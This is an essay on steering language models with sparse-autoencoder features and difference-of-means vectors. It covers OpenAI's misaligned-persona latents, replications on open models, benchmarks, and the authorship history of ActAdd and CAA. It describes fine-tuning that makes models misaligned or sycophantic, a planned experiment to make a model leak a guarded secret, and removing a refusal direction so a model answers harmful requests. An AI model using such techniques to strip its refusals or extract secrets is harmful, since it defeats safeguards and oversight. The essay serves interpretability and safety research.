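OpenAI's researchers identified a weakness in their own procedure within six months. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents whose activations rise most need not be those that cause the behaviour. Steering with all two million latents to find the causal ones would take too much compute, so the ranking may discard the most important ones before anyone tests them. The comparison also requires two closely related models, one of which behaves well.

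Their alternative, latent attribution, needs only the misbehaving model. For a given misaligned answer, it asks how much less likely the answer would become if the activation along a latent's decoder vector returned to its average value. A separate run for every latent would again be too expensive, so the researchers estimate the change from a single gradient $g$, which measures how the model's error on that answer responds to small changes in the activation $a$:

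$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

If the error falls by 0.5 for each unit along $d_i$, so that $g \cdot d_i = -0.5$, and the activation lies 2 units above its average in that direction, then $\delta_i = 1$. Resetting the latent to its average would raise the error by about 1 and make the answer less likely. A latent with the same gradient that sits exactly at its average scores zero, because it could have promoted the answer but did not do so here.

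Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model trained on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and ranked the latents by the difference in attribution between the two answers. The top 100 contained more latents that could steer misalignment than the top 100 under the old ranking. They repeated the test with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not, and again found more steering latents than with the old ranking.

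The same latent ranked first in both tests. It is active on emotionally charged political writing, and the researchers call it "provocative". Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The revised procedure combines inside and outside work even more than the original did. Attribution was already a common tool in outside interpretability research, and Soligo's group had already contrasted good and bad answers from a single model.

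Later the same month, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 latents in the original SAE whose activity had fallen most after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest fall is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. In web text, it activates on instructional, explanatory writing. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

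Steering this latent up brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, the best result of any latent. Many of the latents that best re-aligned the models could make GPT-4o misaligned only to a limited extent when steered down. OpenAI concludes that training on bad advice strengthens misaligned characters and weakens the usual one, and that latents for the usual character protect against misalignment. Anthropic's Assistant Axis rests on a similar idea.

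### Tests on open models

Outsiders cannot examine GPT-4o's activations, so they have had to test OpenAI's claims on models with public weights. Arditi and Chen began similar work in May 2025, before OpenAI published. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's results and released what they had as a partial replication, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). They were in Anthropic's Fellows Program at the time, so their work came from outside OpenAI but was not independent of the large laboratories.

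Their method was slightly different. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, and took the difference in mean activations between each original model and its misaligned version at the last token before the answer. They then looked for the SAE features whose decoder vectors were closest in direction to this difference. In Llama, one of these features was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an evil character, much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent. Switching off ten selected features in one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. In Llama, the activation of the same features also rose surprisingly far in a model trained on good advice, so it is unclear how specific they are to misalignment.

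Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled for changes due to the subject of the training data alone. For each of four open models, they compared a version fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security answers with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field. They followed OpenAI's diffing method but used existing SAEs, two released by Arditi and Chen and two by Google. In each field, they took the 200 features whose activation rose most and the 200 whose activation fell most. They chose about 30 of these per model by reading their descriptions, then steered with each, using OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherence.

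| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering | Rates after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

OpenAI's central result therefore holds beyond GPT-4o, though results differ greatly between models. In the two Gemma models, but no others, a single feature produced more misalignment than any fine-tuning run. The strongest such feature, in Gemma 3, activates on attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored", and Vetter and colleagues consider it similar to the toxic persona latent.

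Most of the chosen features had no such effect, but the choice still helped. In three of the models, the chosen features reached average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for 50 features picked at random from the same top 200. How far a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered, the weakness that Dupre la Tour and Mossing had described.

Steering could also reduce misalignment. Strengthening a Llama feature connected with the assistant's role cut misalignment in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%, in line with OpenAI's finding about the assistant persona. But steering with the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it, so how strongly a feature can produce the behaviour is a poor guide to whether it causes the behaviour in a given fine-tuned model.

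Vetter and colleagues also investigated where the features come from. According to OpenAI, a model learns various characters from its pre-training text, and training on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation, as well as much sarcastic opinion writing. They then fine-tuned three of the models on such documents, lightly edited and arranged as answers to questions. This did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

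When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that datasets written by people, including vulnerable code and wrong mathematics, barely activated the toxic persona latent. So the match between the features and villains in web text is only a correlation so far. A direct test would require adding or removing such documents during pre-training, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

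## Is steering with a learned feature a different method from adding a vector?

If feature steering is a separate method, Anthropic could have reached Golden Gate Claude through its work on SAEs, without ActAdd or CAA. If an SAE only supplies another vector to add, then the last step of both Golden Gate Claude and OpenAI's misaligned-persona experiments used a method that ActAdd and CAA had made public by 2023, regardless of who first suggested it inside each company.

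Templeton and colleagues classify their own experiments as activation steering, a family of techniques that change a model's activations while it runs. They say the change can come either from example texts or from the features that dictionary learning finds. Clamping a feature also adds a vector, though the procedure looks different. Anthropic's software runs an SAE with up to 34 million features on every token, changes one feature's strength, rebuilds the activation and adds back the reconstruction error. The result is the original activation plus that feature's vector, scaled by the change in its strength.

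### What clamping adds

For a single token, let $x$ be the activation in the residual stream, $d$ the decoder vector of the chosen feature, $f$ the feature's strength on this token and $c$ the target value for that strength. Then $x$ is the sum of the chosen feature's contribution $fd$, the rest of the SAE's reconstruction $r$, and the error $e$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

$$x = r + f d + e$$

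Clamping replaces $f$ with $c$ and leaves $r$ and $e$ as they were:

$$x' = r + c\,d + e$$

Subtracting the first line from the second removes $r$ and $e$, which gives

$$x' = x + (c - f)\,d$$

Clamping therefore adds a vector that always lies along $d$, and only its length depends on the token. The other features and the error drop out of the formula, so the result doesn't depend on how well the SAE rebuilds the activation. Even if the SAE has millions of features, clamping one of them needs only its direction and a way to measure how active it already is. In Anthropic's design, that measurement is the dot product of $x$ and one encoder vector, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero.

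Where the feature is inactive, $f$ is zero and the formula becomes $x' = x + c\,d$. This is the steering equation that ActAdd and CAA use, with $c$ as the multiplier and $d$ as the steering vector. Fewer than 300 of Anthropic's features were active on an average token, so clamping and plain addition are the same operation for almost any feature on almost any token.

Clamping a feature differs from adding a fixed vector where the feature is already active. In a made-up example, the bridge feature's strongest activation in the training data is 8, and a researcher clamps it to ten times that value, 80. Before clamping, its activation is 0 on "recipe" and 6 on "Gate".

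| Token | Strength before | Clamping to 80 adds | Strength after clamping | Plain addition adds | Strength after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "recipe" | 0 | $80d$ | 80 | $80d$ | 80 |
| "Gate" | 6 | $74d$ | 80 | $80d$ | 86 |

How much this matters depends on the target. The next table applies the formula to targets that Anthropic's researchers used, assuming that no token exceeds $m$, the feature's maximum in the training data. Plain addition would add the amount in the third column to every token.

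| Target | Feature | Added where the feature is silent | Added where it is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m$ | Hatred and slurs | $20m$ | $19m$ |
| $10m$ | Golden Gate Bridge | $10m$ | $9m$ |
| $5m$ | Secrecy | $5m$ | $4m$ |
| $2m$ | Internal conflict | $2m$ | $m$ |
| $0$ | Arabic script, in the one-layer model | $0$ | $-m$ |
| $-2m$ | Dialogue and assistants | $-2m$ | $-3m$ |

At the strength that made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, clamping the feature and adding its vector differ by a tenth at most, and only on the few tokens already about the bridge. Adding the vector would very probably have produced much the same behavior. The same goes for the hatred feature, which made Claude alternate between racist abuse and disgust at its own words.

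At low or negative targets, clamping a feature does differ from adding a fixed vector. Setting a feature to zero removes whatever activation is present and leaves tokens where the feature is inactive unchanged, which no fixed vector can do. The methods also differ for the dialogue feature. Templeton and colleagues report that it responds especially reliably to prompts in the chat format, so it was already active in the conversations they steered, and clamping it to $-2m$ pushed the model further than subtracting $2m$ would have.

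But setting a strength does not require an SAE. Zou and colleagues removed a concept by projection from a direction they had found with PCA, and Allbert and colleagues later set the activation's strength along a difference of means. The origin of the direction and the operation performed with it are separate choices, and researchers have used all four combinations:

| Origin of the direction | Add a fixed amount | Set the strength to a value |
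|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | CAA, persona vectors | Allbert and colleagues' personality traits |
| SAE | OpenAI's misaligned-persona latents | Golden Gate Claude |

Wang and colleagues added a fixed multiple of the decoder vector at every token instead of clamping, so they did not need the encoder for this step. This also took less compute, because their TopK SAE compares all 2.1 million latents to decide which are active on a token.

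OpenAI steers in the same way as contrastive activation addition (CAA) except for the choice of tokens, and the method used for Golden Gate Claude is so close to CAA that the difference hardly matters. Any claim that the laboratories have a separate method therefore has to rest on how they found their directions.

### How a feature relates to a difference of means

The two kinds of direction are not strangers to each other. An exact relationship between them follows from the definitions. For any activation,

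$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e$$

Average this over a set of texts that show a trait, do the same for a set that do not, and subtract. The constant $b$ cancels, and what is left is the difference of means:

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{without}}\right) d_i + \left(\bar{e}^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{e}^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

Every difference of means is a weighted sum of the SAE's feature directions, plus a remainder that the SAE does not capture. Each feature's weight is its average strength in the texts with the trait minus its average strength in the texts without it.

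Suppose evil and helpful answers differ in four features: villainous speech with a weight of 0.9, insults with 0.4, short sentences with 0.3 and polite phrases with −0.5. Adding the whole vector pushes the model along all four, so it also writes shorter sentences, even if nobody wanted that. Steering with the villain feature pushes it along only that one. Tom White's first smile vectors had the same problem because they mixed in the sex of the face. With a good SAE, he could have picked out the smile alone.

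Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked latents by how much their average strength rose. That rise is the weight in the sum above, with "after" and "before" in place of "with" and "without". In effect, they took a difference of means between two models, split it into 2.1 million parts, and tried steering with the parts that had grown most. Arditi and Chen made the connection explicit when they searched for the SAE features closest in direction to a difference of means.

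An SAE therefore lets researchers split a difference of means into features and use texts to work out what each feature means. It can also find features that nobody had thought to look for by contrasting texts. Only tests can show whether a single feature steers better than the whole difference. A single feature should carry less unrelated content. But Templeton and colleagues suspected that they had to clamp features far above their normal range because related features usually fire together, and a difference of means already includes those related features.

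### Anthropic's test on seven concepts

Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with adding a vector on seven concepts for which feature steering had worked and one or two pairs of example texts had been enough to find the feature. They computed a vector for each concept from the same texts by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The activations came from the middle layer at the last token of each text. Where they had originally found a feature from positive examples alone, they wrote negative examples that controlled for everything except the concept.

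They then added multiples of each vector to the model's activations and tuned the strength by hand to the nearest 0.1, lowering it if the output turned to nonsense and raising it if nothing changed.

| Concept | Feature steering | Vector from one or two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Worked | Similarly effective |
| Agreement | Worked | Similarly effective |
| Secrecy | Worked | No useful effect |
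| Sycophancy | Worked | No useful effect |
| Code errors | Worked | No useful effect |
| Self-improving AI | Worked | No useful effect |
| Developing methamphetamine | Worked | No useful effect |

The researchers also tried to interpret each rival direction as they would a feature, by collecting the texts that most strongly activated it. They could not make sense of any of the directions.

They call the comparison qualitative and say that their search over steering strengths was not systematic, although they felt convinced they had not missed anything interesting. They stress that the failures do not show that steering vectors are useless in general. With more examples, they write, other methods may be as effective as features or more so. They expect features to be valuable mainly for uncovering concepts that nobody had thought to specify.

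The last two caveats matter most. The middle column of the table shows only successes because the researchers considered only concepts for which feature steering had worked. A fair count would also include concepts for which a difference of means works and no feature does. The vectors used for comparison were also about as weak as such vectors can be, because each was made from one or two pairs of texts. CAA uses hundreds of pairs to average out accidental differences between the texts. The test is closer to a comparison with ActAdd, which does use a single pair, and Turner and colleagues also found that several of their vectors failed. It therefore shows very little about how feature steering compares with CAA.

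Wang and colleagues judged that SAEs let them progress faster in their own project than simpler representation engineering would have. This claim concerns the speed of the research, not the strength of the steering. It is easy to believe, because one SAE gave them a ranked list of candidates to try, along with texts that helped to explain each one, whereas a researcher using contrasting examples has to form a hypothesis before building each vector. However, Soligo's group, working at the same time, got the same two main effects without an SAE.

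### A benchmark with 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built the rival vectors from many more examples. They tested two of Google's open models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each, using SAEs that Google had already published for them. For each test they drew 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of the SAEs' features, so every concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it. This ought to favour SAEs.

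The other vectors were built from 144 examples per concept. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, responded to an instruction and included the concept in its answer. The other half were ordinary answers from the model to be steered.

They then steered each model while it answered ten everyday instructions, at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept was present, whether the answer addressed the instruction, and whether the text was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

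$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \frac{1}{s_3}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any question makes the whole score zero, as when a model talks fluently about the concept but ignores the instruction. The researchers used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept and the other five to score that strength.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is a separate test of how well each method recognises the concept in new text. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

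| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

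The difference of means beat the SAE features at all four layers, clearly in the earlier layer of each model (0.297 against 0.177 in the smaller one, 0.322 against 0.191 in the larger) and slightly in the later layer. It won about 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons. Both methods scored far below prompting, and far below fine-tuning, which scored between 0.615 and 0.741 depending on the method. SAE features did beat linear artificial tomography, the reading method of Zou and colleagues. But Wu and colleagues paired activations at random for it, whereas Zou and colleagues had subtracted matched pairs, so the benchmark may understate what that method can do.

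All the vector methods in the table, including the SAE features, steered by adding a multiple of one vector, yet their scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. The source of the direction evidently determines most of the result, which is the best argument I know of for treating that source as a method in its own right.

A direction that detects a concept well may not steer well. When the researchers used their labelled examples to pick the best-matching SAE feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve. The linear probe was one of the worst steering vectors, although it was almost the best detector. Li and colleagues, Zou and colleagues and Anthropic's study of social bias had all found similar gaps between detection and steering.

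Because Anthropic clamps its features, Wu and colleagues also compared clamping with addition. Clamping did worse, with an average score of 0.088 against 0.165 for addition. The gap was wide at the earlier layer of the smaller model (0.063 against 0.177) and much smaller at the later layer of the larger one (0.120 against 0.140). Clamping to a low value also disturbed the text about as much as clamping to a high one, which the researchers call odd.

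The algebra gives no reason to expect a gap this large. On tokens where the feature is inactive, the two operations are identical at equal strength, so the difference must come from tokens where it was already active, or from details such as the range of strengths tested. They also tried raising the feature only where it fell short of the target, much as Lu and colleagues do on the Assistant Axis, and the score barely changed (0.090). Clamping is therefore unlikely to have done badly because it held down features that were naturally strong. The gap shrank so much between the two models that it may not hold for a model like Claude 3 Sonnet.

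The benchmark puts the SAEs at a disadvantage in ways unrelated to steering. The automatic descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor scores to this. The SAEs were also small, with about 16,000 features for the smaller model and 131,000 for the larger one, compared with up to 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The biggest difference from the laboratories' work is how the features were selected. Wu and colleagues chose features by their descriptions, without testing whether the features could steer. OpenAI steered with 1,000 latents and kept ten, and in the open models that Vetter and colleagues tested, only a minority of the features picked by description caused misalignment. An average over features chosen by description will therefore look much worse than the few that a laboratory publishes. Anthropic compared its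 successful features with vectors made from one or two examples, while the benchmark compared untested features with vectors made from 144. Neither compared the best features with the best vectors.

### What feature steering costs

Comparing how two methods fail is another way to tell whether they differ. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped one feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it refuse harmful requests more often. Earlier studies had found that steering vectors can damage a model's other abilities, but O'Brien and colleagues considered it unclear whether steering with SAEs would do the same.

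The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, then asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to do. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped these features to 12, counted refusals on a sample of 250 questions, and kept the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect. They found it using one text and a round of trial steering, without contrasting examples.

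| Measure | No intervention | System prompt | Feature clamped to 10 | Feature clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.33% | 69.50% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.03% | 18.10% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.80% | 68.00% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.50% | 83.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

Steering increased refusals as intended, but almost everything else got worse. The model's test scores fell because it gave wrong answers, and the researchers found no case in which it declined a test question. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, it developed a strong preference for option C.

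They suspected that a refusal feature might be a special case, so they tried a philosophy feature found in the same way, and it could do even more damage. One steered answer credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.81% to 79.97% and lowered MMLU from 67.95% to 59.09%.

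These losses are much larger than the modest ones in the CAA paper, but Panickssery and colleagues steered a different model less strongly, and their refusal vector also had less effect. O'Brien and colleagues compared their feature with a system prompt and with a technique that steers the model's attention, but their main results did not include a comparison with a difference-of-means vector. They did show that steering with a single extracted feature still involves the familiar trade-off between control and ability. This is expected from the formula for clamping, because a large push along any direction moves the activations outside the range the later layers were trained on.

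Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, re-examined Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that those features can steer a model. Because outsiders cannot inspect the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet, they used published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and assumed that different models develop broadly similar features. They extracted features and steered with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. In their view, the method gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often falls short of the reliability that safety-critical uses need.

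The earlier methods ActAdd and CAA also depend on the layer and the strength, so the study's findings on this point don't set feature steering apart. The difficulty of telling similar features apart does more to weaken the case for a separate method. Splitting a difference of means into parts is useful because people can choose the right part, and it is less useful if they cannot distinguish that part from its neighbours. Ronge and colleagues also point out that Anthropic relies on steering both to confirm that a feature's label is right and to control the model. If steering is fragile, it does both less well. Their evidence comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, though, and whether it applies to Anthropic's far larger SAEs depends on their assumption that models resemble one another.

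### Results in favour of SAEs

Other comparisons have favored SAEs. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Adam Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, in its code. No method in that comparison gave better control without a greater loss of ability. They also cite Aleksandar Makelov, who found in the same year that SAE features match supervised ones for steering on a name-completion task like the one Cunningham and others had used. Both tasks were narrow and had easily defined measures of success, while the benchmark used hundreds of loosely described concepts and a language model as judge. This may partly explain the different results.

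Some researchers no longer treat the two as rivals. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hybrid by Sviatoslav Chalnev and others, who used the activity of SAE features to select steering vectors. Wu and colleagues also say that the approaches can complement each other. They then computed difference-of-means vectors for about 16,000 concepts as a supervised replacement for an SAE's list of features, and generating the examples cost under a cent per concept. But they took the list of concepts from descriptions of SAE features, so their method still depended on a trained SAE.

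The case for calling feature steering a separate method is strongest in how it finds directions, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can turn up concepts that nobody thought to contrast, such as internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet or sarcasm in GPT-4o. Once a direction is found, adding it to the residual stream is the same step that Turner and colleagues published in 2023, and there is little evidence that SAE directions steer better than a well-made difference of means.

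### An experiment that would settle it

The existing comparisons vary the source of the direction, the amount of data, the degree of selection and sometimes the operation, all at the same time. A better one would change them one by one. The researchers would fix a list of concepts before steering with anything, and prepare four directions for each concept in the same layer of the same model:

- the SAE feature whose description fits best
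- the SAE feature that steers best in a trial on separate prompts
- a difference of means from two examples
- a difference of means from several hundred matched pairs

A fair comparison would use directions of the same length and test each one with both addition and clamping. A difference of means can be clamped if a dot product is used to measure its strength. Both kinds of direction would also need the same number of trials. If the features get 1,000 trials, the difference of means should get 1,000 variants of its prompts and token positions.

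The comparison should measure how much each method changes the intended behaviour at an equal loss of general ability, and how much it changes other behaviours unintentionally. If an SAE only supplies a direction, the advantage of features should disappear as the vector is computed from more contrastive pairs. If a single feature still causes fewer side effects however many pairs are used, SAEs offer a kind of control that subtracting activations does not.

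OpenAI's remark about speed needs a different test. One could fine-tune several models to have a fault each, then give them to teams that do not know what the faults are. Some teams would have an SAE and the others only tools for contrasting texts, and the organisers would record how long each team took to find and correct the fault. The faults would have to be hard to guess, since a team that suspects sycophancy from the start can write contrasting prompts for it in minutes.

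Outside researchers could run both experiments on open models today, but results from Gemma and Llama with small SAEs may not carry over well to Claude or GPT-4o. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have the activations of those models and SAEs with millions of features for them.

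## Who wrote the papers, and who counts as outside

Steering with an SAE feature and steering with a difference of means end in the same operation, so comparing methods cannot settle whether the laboratories learned that operation from outsiders. Author lists provide separate evidence. They can show that people who had worked on ActAdd, CAA or RepE later worked on the laboratories' papers, or that some of them were already laboratory staff when they did that work.

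Printed affiliations can mislead, because researchers often update them when they revise a paper. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the ActAdd paper, listed Monte MacDiarmid as an "Independent Scholar" in its first version, from August 2023, and none of its six authors gave Anthropic as an affiliation. A 2024 version, which includes tests on Llama 3, lists MacDiarmid under Anthropic. Someone who saw only the later version could easily think that Anthropic staff had worked on ActAdd. Judged by who employed the researchers when they did the work, it came from outside.

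Three of the 2023 authors listed SERI MATS (now MATS) as their affiliation. The programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, appears repeatedly in the history of steering.

| Work | Affiliations |
|---|---|
| ActAdd, first version, August 2023 | SERI MATS (Alexander Turner, Lisa Thiergart, Ulisse Mini), independent (MacDiarmid); nobody under Anthropic |
| RepE, October 2023 | Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon University and other universities |
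| ActAdd, 2024 version | DeepMind (Turner), MIRI, University of Bristol, Arb Research, MATS, Anthropic (MacDiarmid), one independent researcher |
| CAA, version revised in 2024 | Anthropic for three of the six authors |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024 | Anthropic for all 26 authors |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, June 2025 | OpenAI for all authors |
| *Persona vectors*, August 2025 | Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic, Constellation, Truthful AI |

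### MacDiarmid, Hume and Golden Gate Claude

*Scaling Monosemanticity* shares only one author with ActAdd, MacDiarmid, so he is the obvious candidate for the person who brought steering to Anthropic. The Nicholas Turner listed on *Scaling Monosemanticity* is not ActAdd's Alexander Turner.

MacDiarmid's part in each project was limited. According to Alexander Turner's *gpt2 steering paper announcement*, David Udell wrote the online post that formed the basis of the ActAdd paper, Turner coordinated the work and secured the funding, and MacDiarmid "ran additional experiments". These were probably among the systematic tests that the group added when it turned the post into a paper. One of those tests found that the "weddings" vector barely affected GPT-2-XL's recall of simple facts. On *Scaling Monosemanticity*, MacDiarmid contributed examples of steering, while Jack Lindsey led the steering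 experiments.

MacDiarmid brought practical experience of steering a deep language model, which Anthropic's one-layer experiments could not have provided. But he did not co-write the paper that reported Anthropic's pinning experiment. Because he co-wrote both ActAdd and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Golden Gate team very probably knew of ActAdd, but this is only weak evidence that the team took its procedure from there.

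Contact between the two groups also began before MacDiarmid's move. Tristan Hume had co-written Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022 and would be an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. By May 2023 he had suggested an experiment to the ActAdd group, which Turner wrote down from memory:

- Tell a capable model a secret, such as "I hate dogs", and instruct it not to repeat the secret without a password.
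- Question the model until it is clear that it won't give the secret away.
- Find a vector for being unable to keep secrets, add it to the activations, and see whether the model now reveals its secrets in many different situations.

Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months. A year later, Templeton and colleagues made Claude 3 Sonnet reveal a word that it had claimed to forget, by clamping a feature for internal conflict. The resemblance to Hume's plan is suggestive but loose, because nobody had given Claude a password or secret to protect, and the researchers did not start from a chosen concept. There is no evidence that Hume's idea led to their experiment. Still, his suggestion is better evidence of contact than a shared employer would be, because it shows that an Anthropic researcher was considering what adding vectors could do when the method was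 new.

Outside steering research also drew on Anthropic's work. Turner and colleagues say that their hypothesis about directions in activation space follows *Toy Models of Superposition*, so Hume had helped write one of the papers on which ActAdd's reasoning rests. Their reasoning also came from shard theory, which Turner helped to formulate. It holds that a trained network has many motives, each active in certain situations, and no single overriding goal. If so, the goal a model is pursuing at a given moment should depend more on its short-lived activations than on its fixed weights, and changing the activations might redirect it. MATS's *Team Shard*, a page about the research group Turner mentors, credits shard theory with helping to produce steering vectors. Anthropic's researchers had no such theory of goals in mind when they pinned features in 2023 to check their interpretations. The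 two groups had different reasons for changing activations, but both assumed that concepts correspond to directions, and ActAdd took that assumption partly from Anthropic.

Personal links are stronger evidence of outside influence on Golden Gate Claude's sparse autoencoder (SAE) than on its steering. At Anthropic, Hoagy Cunningham tested SAEs on the residual stream, which closely matched his earlier work outside the company. MacDiarmid contributed examples. These are less closely tied to earlier work on ActAdd, since someone with no experience of it could have supplied them once the steering software existed.

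### Alexander Turner and the MATS projects

Alexander Turner is an author of both ActAdd and CAA, and there is no record of him working at Anthropic or OpenAI. He was with SERI MATS when the ActAdd paper appeared and had joined Google DeepMind by November 2023. *Team Shard* now describes him as an independent researcher. Because of his move to DeepMind, the 2024 version of ActAdd lists two large AI companies, but neither employed its authors when they invented the method.

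MATS's mentor profile *Alex Turner* lists the steering work from the groups he supervised. They began with a small network that had learned to guide a mouse through a maze towards cheese. By adding and subtracting activation vectors, the researchers could make the network ignore the cheese or head for the top right corner, without further training. The groups next steered GPT-2-XL, then applied CAA to Llama 2 during the fourth round of MATS, and then developed a method for discovering behaviours with steering vectors without choosing the behaviours in advance. That last project was a different way of seeking the advantage that Anthropic claims for SAEs.

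The profile also gives the maze project too much credit when it says the project "introduced the now-staple technique of 'steering vectors'". Subramani and colleagues had used the name in 2022 for vectors that steer a language model, and Turner and colleagues themselves call that work pioneering. The maze project does show that ActAdd grew out of earlier experiments by the same people, and that nobody needed access to a laboratory's models to develop it.

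### CAA's authors and its data

CAA is only partly an outside method. Nina Panickssery (the first author), Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger are listed under Anthropic on the paper. Turner is one of the three authors who are not.

The affiliations may again reflect where people worked at the time of the revision rather than when they did the work. The version that lists them cites an online post accessed on 9 February 2024, so it came at least two months after the first version of December 2023. Panickssery had already published posts on steering models to red-team them and on sycophancy datasets by mid-October 2023. MATS counts CAA among its projects, and Panickssery and colleagues thank the MATS team for its support. Panickssery probably began the work as a MATS participant and was at Anthropic by the time of the revision. Hubinger is harder to count as an outsider because he had co-written an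 Anthropic paper in 2022, though that alone does not make him an employee.

Most of CAA's examples came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper in which Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic used language models to write test questions about the behaviour of other language models. Despite the paper's title, Panickssery and colleagues mainly used a part of the collection that people had written, called "Advanced AI Risk". GPT-4, an OpenAI model, helped to make the data for two of CAA's seven vectors, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's evaluations.

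The data matters more here than in an ordinary experiment, because a difference of means has only two inputs, the model and the examples. The questions determine which behaviours the researchers can steer and what "corrigibility" or "survival instinct" means as a vector. Anthropic's questions were already multiple choice, with one answer marked as showing the behaviour. CAA's main improvement over ActAdd was to use pairs of texts that differ in a single letter, which fits that format so closely that the idea probably came from it. The subtraction and the addition to the residual stream did not come from the dataset, however, and Anthropic had published the questions, so anyone could have used them.

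Hubinger is an author of both CAA and the 2022 paper on evaluations. The evaluations paper shares four other authors with *Scaling Monosemanticity*: Andy Jones, Christopher Olah, Tom Henighan and Tristan Hume. This doesn't show that any of them told the others about steering, since the evaluations paper had more than 60 authors and was not about activations. But it does mean that the people whose independence is in question were often colleagues on other work.

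### The Anthropic Fellows Program

*Persona vectors* is the hardest paper to classify, because it carries Anthropic's name but people outside its staff led the research. Its authors, in order, are Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey. Chen and Arditi were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic announced at the end of 2024 to fund AI safety research by people it does not employ. Anthropic pays fellows a stipend, covers their computing costs and has its researchers mentor them for about six months. Fellows usually work on openly available models, as Chen and Arditi did, and publish under their own names.

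If only employment matters, Chen and Arditi are outsiders, and an Anthropic paper about steering is largely outside work. If funding and supervision matter, they are closer to temporary staff. Neither answer is very satisfactory, because a company that chooses the fellows, pays for the computing, mentors the project and announces the result on its own website has a large share in the work, but the fellows bring the methods they already know.

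Arditi, the second author on *Persona vectors*, already knew difference-of-means steering. In 2024, a year before that paper, he was a MATS participant and the first author on a widely used paper on refusal in chat models. Panickssery, the first author on CAA, was a co-author. They computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests on open models, using the same subtraction as CAA and *Persona vectors*. Removing the resulting direction made a model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

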